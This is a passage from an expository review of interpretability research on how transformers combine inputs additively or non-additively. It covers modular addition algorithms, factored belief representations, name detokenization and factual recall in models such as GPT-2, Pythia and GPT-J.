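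**Distance irrelevance** measures whether the score of the right answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of this score among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. Low values indicate Pizza, where the score varies mainly with the difference. Typical values are 0 to 0.4 for Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for Clock.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
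|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The constant-attention model's high symmetricity is weak evidence of what it learned, because constant weights make its output depend almost entirely on the sum from the start of training. The shape of its scores is better evidence. When the embeddings were reduced to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in all scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

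Zhong and colleagues also trained models whose attention mixed constant and ordinary weights. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the measures shifted from values typical of Pizza to those typical of Clock, and this shift came at a higher share in wider models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since an attention weight remains a single number. These results cover only models with circular embeddings, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers in the experiments. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper left those models' algorithms largely unexplained.

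### One algorithm or two

Two later papers by an overlapping group argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine it modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 with remainders of 3 and 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows down the answer, but less exactly, to numbers that are close together on its circle. Combining a few frequencies leaves one candidate. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of p to separate the correct answer by a clear margin. The number of frequencies that trained networks used grew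 at about this rate.

They also found that the input to most first-layer neurons fitted one wave in a plus one wave in b, which is additive in a and b. This held in plain MLPs and in transformers with either kind of attention. In later layers of deeper transformers, the fit also needed waves in a + b.

The inputs to neurons of one frequency would lie on a circle if attention had already added the angles, as in Clock, and would fill a disc if it had averaged the embeddings. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one Clock and one Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found a disc in both, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions. They then trained 703 networks of each type. With either kind of attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were nearly equal on their circle. The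 distributions of these peaks for the two types differed by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a standard measure of distance, while both were at least 0.17 away from those of MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side.

The two kinds of transformer still differ. On the same measure, their distributions of gradient symmetricity were 0.78 apart, although neither of Zhong and colleagues' tests separated every pair of models. Some neurons in the models with ordinary attention also received a wave in a + b, which an average of embeddings cannot contain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity in these models. The evidence thus favours a difference of degree, in which attention sometimes does part of the multiplication but the MLP does most of it.

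The MLPs that receive the embeddings side by side avoid the problem with opposite numbers. Each neuron's input is still a sum of a term from a and a term from b, but the neuron can read a and b at different angles, so 1 and 7 no longer cancel in every neuron. This corresponds to additive matrix binding, Ax + By, whereas averaging corresponds to x + y. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that even with random, independent angles, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows, provided each ReLU neuron reads one wave in a plus one in b and writes at the sum of their angles.

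Similar computations occur in models trained on more than modular addition. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a two-layer transformer learned a task that combines arithmetic with variable assignment. The input to one of its second-layer neurons closely matched the theoretical wave pattern for modular addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a Clock-like method for ordinary addition in GPT-J, an open language model from 2021. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads restored more than 80% of the model's behaviour, and helices in a, b and a + b fitted the heads' outputs well. GPT-J has many layers, so a head whose output depends on a + b may be copying a result that an earlier MLP computed.

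In the small models with constant attention, however, the interaction between the two numbers clearly arises in the MLP. Attention gives the MLP a sum that is exactly additive in the two embeddings, and the MLP computes a non-additive answer from it.

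## Five hidden factors packed into one token

In modular addition, each number has its own token, and attention has to combine the two numbers. *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on data in which every token carries information about five hidden processes at once. The transformers represented a belief about each process in its own subspace, so their vectors were close to additive. Most of this structure is already present in the token embeddings, so it can't come from attention.

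### Joint and factored beliefs

Suppose there are two hidden processes with two states each. After some context, an ideal predictor gives the states of process 1 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and those of process 2 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The processes are conditionally independent given the context if learning the state of one would not change the belief about the other. The probability of each pair of states is then a product:

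| | Process 2 in state A (0.6) | Process 2 in state B (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 in state A (0.8) | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Process 1 in state B (0.2) | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A joint representation stores the whole table. Its four entries sum to one, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored representation stores only the two separate beliefs, which take one dimension each because 0.8 determines 0.2. For processes with d₁, d₂, … states, the dimensions are

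joint: d₁ × d₂ × … − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + …

For five processes with three dimensions each, the joint representation has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one has 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.

If the separate beliefs are the factors, the factored representation is additive by construction, but the joint one is not, because the effect of changing one belief depends on the other. If the belief about process 1 changes from 0.8 to 0.5, the two entries in the top row of the table fall by 0.18 and 0.12. If process 2 were equally likely to be in either state, both entries would fall by 0.15.

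When the processes are conditionally independent, the factored representation loses no information, because multiplying the separate beliefs restores the table. Otherwise, it loses the correlation between them. For example, if two processes with two states each are certain to be in the same state, and either state is equally likely, the separate beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5 for each process. The separate beliefs are also 0.5 and 0.5 when all four pairs of states are equally likely, so the factored representation can't distinguish the two cases.

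Shai and colleagues give a condition under which the beliefs stay independent. With each new token, an ideal predictor multiplies the joint belief by that token's matrix, then rescales the result to sum to one. If the initial belief is a product of beliefs about each process, and every entry of the matrix is a product of one entry from each process's own matrix, the update splits into smaller separate updates that can run in parallel.

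### Three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks

Three of the five processes are copies of Mess3 with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, a setting that Piotrowski and colleagues also used. The other two are Bloch Walks. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate a Bloch Walk, but a system with one quantum bit of memory can. For a Bloch Walk, a point in a two-dimensional disc contains everything the past reveals about the future, as a point in the two-dimensional triangle of beliefs does for Mess3.

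At every step, each Mess3 process emits one of three sub-tokens and each Bloch Walk one of four. The generator merges the five sub-tokens into a single whole number, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. For example, the sub-tokens 2, 0, 1, 3 and 2 become

2 + 3 × 0 + 9 × 1 + 27 × 3 + 108 × 2 = 308

A marker for the start of the sequence brings the vocabulary to 433. The token numbers are only labels, and the transformer begins training with an unrelated random embedding for each. Tokens 307 and 308 differ in only one sub-token, but the model has to learn this from how they occur in sequences.

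### Counting dimensions

The main transformer had four layers with three heads each. After training, a linear regression on the residual stream after the last MLP accurately recovered the beliefs about all five processes. A linear readout can also recover each belief from a joint representation by adding entries, as in the table above, where 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, so this result doesn't show that the model represents the beliefs separately.

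The regression also cannot distinguish beliefs about hidden states from predictions of the next sub-tokens. Balcells and colleagues made this point about Mess3, and it also applies to these Bloch Walks. If the point in the disc has coordinates u and v, the probabilities of the four sub-tokens are 0.25 + 0.15u, 0.25 − 0.15u, 0.25 + 0.15v and 0.25 − 0.15v, so the probabilities and the coordinates determine each other linearly.

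The number of dimensions does separate the two hypotheses. Shai and colleagues counted how many principal components they needed to explain 95% of the variance in the vectors. The count was about 100 before training, fell below 10 early in training, and then settled at 11. A joint representation would need about 136 components, fewer than its 242 dimensions because they vary by different amounts. Transformers with up to 480 numbers in each residual vector also tended toward the factored form, so a lack of space alone does not explain the result. The remaining 5% of the variance could still contain interactions between the processes.

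The result also held when the processes influenced one another in a chain, with the sub-token from one process selecting the parameters of the next. For example, a sub-token could switch a Mess3 process between x = 0.15, 0.11 and 0.5. The processes were then no longer independent, but they were conditionally independent given the context, because each observed token reveals all five sub-tokens and therefore which parameters applied. Ten components again explained 95% of the variance.

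### Varying one factor at a time

To find the subspace that belongs to a single process, Shai and colleagues used what they call a vary-one analysis:

1. They fixed the sub-token sequences of four processes and generated many sequences for the fifth.
2. They recorded the model's vectors and subtracted their mean. In an additive representation, this removes everything the four fixed processes contribute.
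3. They repeated this for many choices of the four fixed sequences and pooled the centred vectors.
4. They ran a principal component analysis on the pool and took the first few components as the subspace of the varied process.

Each process should need only two components in a factored representation. In a joint representation, the effect of varying one process depends on the beliefs about the other four, so the pooled vectors would spread over many more directions.

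In the trained model, capturing 95% of the variance took a total of 14 components when each of the five processes was analyzed separately, and 12 when the data for all five were pooled. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces shared no directions, so the subspaces overlap slightly. The Bloch Walks used more dimensions than predicted, each needing four components to reach 95%. Two components for each Mess3 process would account for the rest of the 14.

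Shai and colleagues treat equal totals as a sign of orthogonality, but this is a weak test. Dimensions add up for any subspaces that share no direction, even if the angles between them are small. For example, two lines along which the vectors vary equally count as two dimensions at the 95% threshold as long as they are more than about 26° apart.

Their second measure tests orthogonality directly by comparing two subspaces through their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. The overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. For example, two planes with principal angles of 60° and 90° have an overlap of (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125.

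Before training, the subspaces overlapped substantially. With random embeddings, changing any sub-token replaces the token's vector with an unrelated one, so no process has directions of its own. During training, the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only in each process's first two components. These contained most of the predicted triangle or disc, while the later components explained little of the variance.

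Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that the processes were less cleanly separated in a similar model, which also had five processes and 432 tokens but only three layers and different process parameters. For each process, Levinson looked for the principal components of the first-layer vectors that best displayed it. Every projection onto these components also clearly separated the sub-tokens of at least one other process, which Levinson interprets as several processes sharing the same linear directions.

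However, principal components can mix processes even when their subspaces are exactly orthogonal. If the vectors vary equally in two orthogonal planes, any set of perpendicular axes in the combined four-dimensional space is a valid set of principal components, including axes halfway between the planes. The projections are therefore compatible with the low overlaps that Shai and colleagues measured, though the models may also differ. Levinson still recovered all five processes without labels by grouping the entries of a sparse autoencoder, but the R² of the fit ranged from 0.31 to 0.89.

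### Noise that correlates the factors

In another experiment, Shai and colleagues gave each token a probability ε of being replaced by a random one. The input doesn't mark which tokens were replaced. Each token carries information about either all five processes or none, so the beliefs about the processes become correlated.

A smaller example with two hidden bits shows the effect. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half the time, the token contains the true values of both bits. Otherwise, the generator picks one of the four possible pairs of values at random. Suppose the token is 1, 1.

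| Hidden bits | Correct belief | Product of the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| 1, 0 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 0, 1 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Each bit is 1 with probability 0.75. Multiplying the bits' separate probabilities gives half the true probability that both are 0. If one bit turns out to be 0, the report was random, so the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A factored representation cannot capture this dependence between the bits.

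Shai and colleagues trained transformers at eight noise levels between 0 and 0.5. At every level, the vectors first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At noise levels up to 0.05, the final distribution of variance differed only slightly from the noiseless case. At 0.1 and above, the models used more dimensions as training continued and their predictions improved. Even at the highest noise levels, the distribution of variance remained closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

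Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that they tend to learn factored solutions even when other solutions predict better. A simpler explanation for the early collapse could be that training often makes the largest improvements in prediction first, and the separate beliefs probably provide most of the improvement. On either account, a nearly additive representation partway through training doesn't show that the factors are independent in the data.

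### Structure that exists before attention

After training, the embedding matrix had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, so the embeddings varied in about 12 directions. An additive code for the sub-tokens requires 12 dimensions, because a process with three possible sub-tokens takes two and a process with four takes three (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12). The beliefs require only ten, because beliefs about a Bloch Walk lie in a two-dimensional disc even though it has four possible sub-tokens. Successive principal components also grouped the tokens by the sub-tokens of different processes. The embedding of token 308 was therefore close to a mean vector plus one vector for each of its five sub-tokens.

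The embedding matrix could store 432 unrelated vectors, as it does before training. The model learned the additive arrangement, and no attention head has added anything at this point in the network.

In this experiment, attention sums over positions, combining the information earlier tokens carry about each process, whereas the factored representation is a sum over processes. A head whose attention weights don't depend on the tokens keeps the processes' contributions separate, but only because the embeddings already separate them.

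Shai and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a vector forward, on the same five processes. They used simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, which add gates, all without attention. In a simple network with 32 numbers in its vector, ten principal components again explained about 95% of the variance. With 64 numbers, it took about 16. Neither vector was large enough for a joint representation. A vector of 256 numbers was, but its distribution of variance was still closer to the factored prediction. LSTMs spread the variance over more components, even with 32 numbers. The tendency to factor was stronger in transformers, and it isn't clear whether this comes from the architecture or from differences in training. But summing value vectors is evidently not necessary for factoring.

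### From added scores to multiplied probabilities

Both kinds of network end in a softmax, which gives them a reason to use additive vectors. When the processes are conditionally independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five sub-tokens. A softmax exponentiates scores, and exponentiating a sum gives a product:

exp(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₅) = exp(s₁) × exp(s₂) × … × exp(s₅)

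If each process adds its own term to a token's score, the probabilities multiply as they should. The normalising constant also factors, because the vocabulary contains every combination of sub-tokens, so the sum over all 432 combinations splits into a product of five small sums.

For example, if two sub-tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, the logarithms of those probabilities are −0.22 and −0.51. These add up to −0.73, and exp(−0.73) is 0.48, the product of 0.8 and 0.6.

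Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, proved that the connection runs in both directions for models that match texts with images. If the image vectors span the whole space, the vectors for texts such as "a blue bike" and "a red house" are additive in colour and object exactly when the model treats colour and object as conditionally independent given any image. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, extended the result to softmax models in general. For the five processes, the result applies to the final matrix, which stores one output vector for each token. If the sub-tokens are conditionally independent in every context and the context vectors span the space, the output vectors have no interaction terms.

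The 2024 theorem also covers the vector that the final matrix receives. If each process affects only its own sub-token, the part of this vector that comes from one process must be orthogonal to the parts of the output vectors for the other processes. Interactions between the processes can exist only in directions that don't affect the probabilities.

This does not require the processes' subspaces to be orthogonal. Suppose process 1 varies along (1, 0) and process 2 along (1, 1), 45° apart. The output vectors can read process 1 along (1, −1) and process 2 along (0, 1). Each readout has a dot product of 1 with its own process and 0 with the other, so the predictions are exact. The softmax gives a reason for additivity at the end of the network, but it doesn't explain why the subspaces are nearly orthogonal or why the same structure appears in the input embeddings. Noise weakens this reason,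 because the correct prediction then mixes a random token with genuine ones, and the logarithm of such a mixture is not a sum of one term per process.

### Text from one of several sources

In the five-process data, all the processes run at once, but a corpus of text also contains alternatives. A document that begins with "Do not make" might be a forum post or an instruction manual, but usually not both. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) studied sequences that each come entirely from one of several sources. An ideal predictor has to infer both which source is active and what state it is in.

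With two Mess3 sources, A and B, there are six hidden states in total. The belief over all six has the form

(w_A × b_A, w_B × b_B)

where w_A and w_B are the posterior weights of the sources, meaning their probabilities given the tokens so far, and b_A and b_B are the beliefs about the state within each source, assuming that source is active. Each source has its own three coordinates. When a token arrives, the predictor multiplies each block by that source's own matrix, as if it were the only source, and then divides both blocks by the same number so that the six entries sum to one. The blocks affect each other only through this division. As evidence for A accumulates, its triangle of beliefs grows while B's shrinks towards zero. Ray and colleagues call this geometry telescoping.

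The representation is a sum of one vector per source, each in its own subspace, but it is not additive if the factors are the source weights and the beliefs within the sources. Suppose the belief within source A changes from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The first coordinate falls by 0.36 if the weight w_A is 0.9, but by 0.2 if w_A is 0.5. In an additive representation, the change would not depend on the weight.

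Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 127 tokens from two Mess3 sources with different parameters. Both sources used the same three tokens, so no single token could identify the source. A linear map from the residual stream after the third layer recovered the weighted beliefs with an R² of about 0.985 on new sequences, compared with about 0.45 in an untrained network. The variance was also concentrated in fewer dimensions when the tokens clearly indicated one source.

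The weighted beliefs vary in five dimensions, but the probabilities of three possible next tokens vary in only two. The model therefore distinguishes contexts that have the same next-token probabilities but differ in what is likely to follow later, which a single Mess3 source could not have revealed.

As Ray and colleagues point out, a model could keep each source's belief at full size and record the source weights in a separate subspace, instead of multiplying the beliefs by the weights. This representation would be additive and would also take five dimensions, two for each source's belief and one for the weights. Ray and colleagues predict weighted beliefs because they assume that the model updates its beliefs linearly, apart from the rescaling, and reads out probabilities linearly. The high R² supports their prediction, but a stronger test would compare that R² with the one the additive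 alternative would produce.

| | Several processes at once | One of several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the next token | Product of the sub-token probabilities | Weighted average of the sources' predictions |
| Predicted subspaces | One for each process | One for each source |
| Effect of one part on another | None | The weights sum to one, so one source grows as others shrink |

A model can only weigh sources that it has learned to distinguish. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) studied this in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* with simpler sources, called topics, which draw every token of a document independently from a fixed distribution. A predictor that knows all the topics weights each one by its posterior probability. The log evidence for each topic adds up, as in the example with two observations, but the prediction is not additive, because the predictor exponentiates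 these sums, normalises them and multiplies each topic's distribution by its weight.

A predictor that knows none of the topics can use a simpler rule. If the vocabulary has K tokens and one of them has appeared C times among the first t, the rule gives that token a probability of (C + 1)/(t + K). Apart from the normalisation, this is linear in the counts. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on documents from different numbers of topics. With 32 topics, the transformers' predictions came to match those of a predictor that knows the topics. With 8,192, they followed the simpler rule.

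The amount of training data explains the difference. Cagnetta and Christensen derive that a model learns the individual topics only once the training tokens greatly outnumber the parameters that define those topics. The number of parameters is roughly the number of topics times the vocabulary size. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, that is about 16,000, the same as the number of tokens in 128 documents of length 128. In this setting, the transformer first approached the simple rule and began to use the known topics only with more data. Its predictions for documents from new topics then got worse.

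## Names and split words: from added tokens to a recalled fact

Each token in the five-process experiment carried information about several factors, whereas a name such as "Michael Jordan" spreads information about one person across two tokens. Many people share each name, so neither token alone is enough to identify the basketball player. Combining separate tokens into a representation of the whole word or name is called detokenization. In the most closely studied models, early attention layers approximately add the two tokens' vectors, and MLPs then map the sum to facts about the person.

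### How "Jordan" receives "Michael"

Information cannot flow backwards from "Jordan" to "Michael", so the model can combine the two names only at the surname's position or later. Kamoda and colleagues used GPT-2's weights to identify which first-layer heads do this. They split each attention score into terms that depend on the tokens and terms that depend on their positions. In head 7, when the current token is "Jackson", the largest token-to-token terms in the vocabulary are for "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

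They then compared these terms with how often pairs of tokens occur in web text. Head 7 had an average AUROC of 0.88, meaning roughly that a token which precedes the current one in the text outscores a random token 88% of the time. Head 1 scored only 0.40, because it gives higher scores to copies of the current token. The position terms are larger for nearby tokens, so head 7 attends most to a token that is close and plausibly pairs with the current one. The analysis does not explain what stops the model from joining words that are already complete.

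If "Jackson" attends more strongly to "Michael" than to an unlikely partner, the amount of "Michael" in the sum depends on the surname. Attention therefore introduces some interaction before any MLP runs.

### Compound-word neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", in Pythia, a family of open language models. For each term, they searched for MLP neurons that are active on the pair of words but not when either word appears with a different word. Many single neurons met this criterion almost perfectly.

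On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Neurons have to be shared if a layer recognises more phrases than it has neurons, but the model can still distinguish the phrases by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Each sometimes responded more strongly to something else, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. This works because only one pair of tokens can end at any position, and the three neurons have few other triggers in common.

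Neurons in early layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. An AND neuron needs a negative bias, so this fits the explanation. But the evidence is indirect, because Gurnee and colleagues did not switch off the compound-word neurons to see what changed.

### Reducing a lookup to a sum and five MLPs

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain a complete factual lookup. They gave Pythia 2.8B the sentence "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", then the same sentence about another athlete, with the sport left out. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

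The Google DeepMind team, as the researchers behind these posts, then removed as much of the model as they could without destroying its answers. Counting layers from 0, they arrived at three stages:

1. Attention layers 0 and 1 copy information about the first name to the surname's position.
2. MLPs 2 to 6 turn the combined vector into one from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers, mainly one in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

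When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's matrices, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then removed the text before the name and replaced the output of every attention head from layer 2 onwards with its average. The classifier, applied after layer 6, still gave the correct sport for 85% of athletes.

For names of exactly two tokens, the team also froze the attention weights at their averages and replaced the output of MLP 1 with its average. MLP 0 receives only the token at its own position, because Pythia runs the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel. The input to MLP 2 is then exactly

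constant + u(first name) + v(surname)

The five MLPs still produced the right sport for 86% of these athletes, which shows that the lookup needs little more than the sum. "Duncan" has a different vector as a first name than as a surname, much as in additive matrix binding. The formula does not describe the intact model exactly, because the researchers removed any interaction when they froze the weights.

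### What the five MLPs do with the sum

As with the coloured squares and circles, an additive score can't be high for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and low for both Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so the MLPs have to combine the names non-additively. The Google DeepMind team tested two explanations of how they do this.

Several results contradict the simpler account, in which many neurons each compute an AND of a first name and a surname, and each writes all the facts the model knows about that person. Cutting the connections between the MLPs made the answers worse, so the layers build on one another. The team also removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his college, his teams and his shirt number. The neurons that mattered for one fact mostly differed from those that mattered for another.

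A third test measured where the interaction arises. For a given neuron, the team computed

activation(Michael Jordan) − activation(other Jordans) − activation(other Michaels) + activation(other names)

This quantity is zero if the neuron is additive in the two names and positive if it acts as an AND. For neurons that act directly on the layer 16 head, each neuron's own nonlinearity typically produced only about 23% of it. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier MLPs had computed it. The team warned that the experiment involved many subjective choices.

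In the second explanation, "hash and lookup", early MLPs give every full name its own vector, nearly orthogonal to all others, and later MLPs map these vectors to sports. Two results conflict with pure hashing. MLP outputs were larger for known names, though pure hashing would treat known and unknown names alike. Linear probes for the sport also improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a bigger step between layers 4 and 5, but pure hashing would reveal nothing about the sport until the lookup begins.

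The MLPs partly broke the additive structure. On a scale where 0% means exactly additive and 100% means no additive structure remains, most MLP outputs reached 60–70%. The residual stream rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. It changes more slowly because the MLPs only add to the original sum, which remains in the stream.

One neuron in layer 5 was easier to interpret. It was more active for baseball players than for others, with an AUROC of 0.89, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in "External Links". The team concluded that they had mostly failed to explain how the neurons store the facts. There may be little more to explain, since one athlete's sport hardly helps to predict another's, so there is no simple rule to learn.

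### Storing facts in the subject's vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied a setting in which the vectors can hold the facts and the MLP only has to select among them. There are N subjects, each a single token, and R relations, such as birthplace or occupation. For each relation, a random one-to-one assignment gives every subject an answer. The model has to predict the answer from the subject and relation.

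A one-layer transformer can provably answer all N × R questions with embeddings of 6R log N + 1 dimensions and an MLP whose width is proportional to R log N. In the proof's construction, each subject's embedding has R blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. Attention adds the relation's vector, and the MLP passes on only that relation's block.

ReLU neurons can make this selection the same way they compute AND. Let x be a bit in some block, and let g be 1 if the question is about that block's attribute and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(x + g − 1) equals x when g is 1, and 0 when g is 0. Suppose the embedding of Miles Davis contains 101 for "trumpet" in the instrument block and 011 for "Alton" in the birthplace block. For a question about his instrument, the neurons output 101 for the instrument block and 000 for the birthplace block. Adding these outputs gives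 101, the code for "trumpet".

The subject's embedding is additive in the subject's attributes. The MLP's input is additive in the subject and the relation, but the answer is not, because the effect of changing the relation depends on the subject.

Training led to similar solutions. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with constant attention on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. The models could memorise every fact with 128-dimensional learned embeddings, but needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations when the embeddings were random and fixed. A separate linear map for each relation could recover the answers from the learned subject embeddings almost perfectly.

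The strongest evidence for selection comes from replacing the facts. The researchers froze the trained model, drew new random facts, and used the linear maps to construct subject embeddings that encode the new answers. The MLP still produced the correct answer to a substantial share of questions about the new facts, so it cannot merely have memorised the old ones.

Models that are too small also make errors that fit this account. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78–84% of errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. These models had the right subject's attributes but could not separate them cleanly.

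Chained questions, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", are harder. To answer a chain of k relations in one pass, the constructions need either embeddings that grow roughly as Rᵏ or an MLP whose width grows as N × R. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, it needs neither, because it can fetch a new subject embedding at every step.

A pretrained model cannot store Michael Jordan's attributes in the embedding of "Jordan", because everyone with that name shares it, so the model has to construct a vector for him first. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that lookups in the early and middle layers construct this vector, and that the geometric account describes the result. Probes support the idea. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps from the last token of a subject's name to the output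 vector of the answer. On Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the maps ranked the right token first in 53–55% of cases in three pretrained models, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers. These probes show that the attributes are linearly readable, but not that the models select them as the small transformers do.

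### Linear maps from subject to answer

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested how far a linear map can replace everything a model does between the subject's vector s and the answer. For each relation r, they used

answer vector ≈ β W_r s + b_r

where W_r is the average derivative of the model's own computation at eight example subjects. The factor β enlarges the effect of s, which the derivative underestimates because of layer normalisation.

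Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model stated correctly. For almost half of the relations, the map predicted the model's next token more than 60% of the time. But for the chief executives of companies, no linear method they tried exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. They also used the maps in reverse to calculate how to change a subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer, and these edits often succeeded.

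A separate linear map for each relation, W_r s + b_r, is not additive in subject and relation, because changing the subject has a different effect under each W_r. To be additive, all relations would have to share one matrix, with only b_r changing. The simplest such scheme, s + b_r, was clearly less accurate than the full maps.

Rohweder and colleagues exchanged the subject term, βW_r s, between the maps for related relations in OLMo-3-7B. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals gave the right answer for 12 countries. It still gave 12 right answers with the subject term from the map for largest cities, but none with the term removed. When the map for largest cities used the subject term from the map for capitals, its score fell from 12 to 8. For 24 athletes' sports and playing positions, the exchange changed the scores by at most two. Subject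 and relation therefore contribute almost separately in these cases, although two pairs of closely related relations are a small sample.

Rohweder and colleagues also found that the subject's vector largely predicts which relations are linear. The linear map for capitals matched the model 87.5% of the time, and the map for people's fathers 7.5%. They measured how strongly each subject's vector already favours the answer after the neutral words "is known for". Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy of the linear maps.

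The same method revealed incomplete lookups. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the highest-ranked token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. The first name was not enough to override the surname's associations.

Linear maps also have limits within a single relation. *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear* (2024) re-examined GPT-J with facts such as the colour of a banana. The linear approximation generalised better for facts that the model retrieved more accurately and between entities with similar meanings. This dependence on similarity fits a curved function rather than a linear one, because a linear approximation to a curve works best near the points where it is fitted.

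### Adding partial support for an answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found addition at the other end of the model, in the scores for the next token. They split each attention head's direct effect on these scores into contributions from different source tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", several kinds of component favoured the right answer:

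- Subject heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read mainly from "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one.

Only Italy receives support from both the subject and the relation. Subject heads also contribute when their information is irrelevant. For example, one still raised the score of "basketball" after the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

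A transformer's final scores are always a sum of contributions, apart from normalisation, so finding a sum is unsurprising. Chughtai and colleagues reserve the word "additive" for cases in which several components support the right answer in different ways and achieve more together than alone. They give the example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5.

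| Number | Even | Divisible by 3 | Constant | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | No |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The total has no interaction, but the answer is an AND because choosing the answer with the higher score is a nonlinear step. The softmax at the end of a language model has a similar effect. Suppose Michael Jordan's name adds 3 to the scores of "basketball" and "NBA", while "plays the sport of" adds 2 to the scores of "basketball" and "tennis". The totals are 5 for "basketball", 3 for "NBA" and 2 for "tennis". If these were the only options, their probabilities would be 84%, 11% and 4%.

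### Additive in one pair of factors, not in another

The lookup of a name is not additive over the name's tokens, but its result can still add to other contributions at the output. For example, in an invented set of scores for "basketball", the lookup contributes 3 for a known basketball player and the sport relation contributes 2.

| | "plays the sport of" | "is from the country of" |
|---|---|---|
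| Michael Jordan | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Tim Duncan | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Michael Duncan | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

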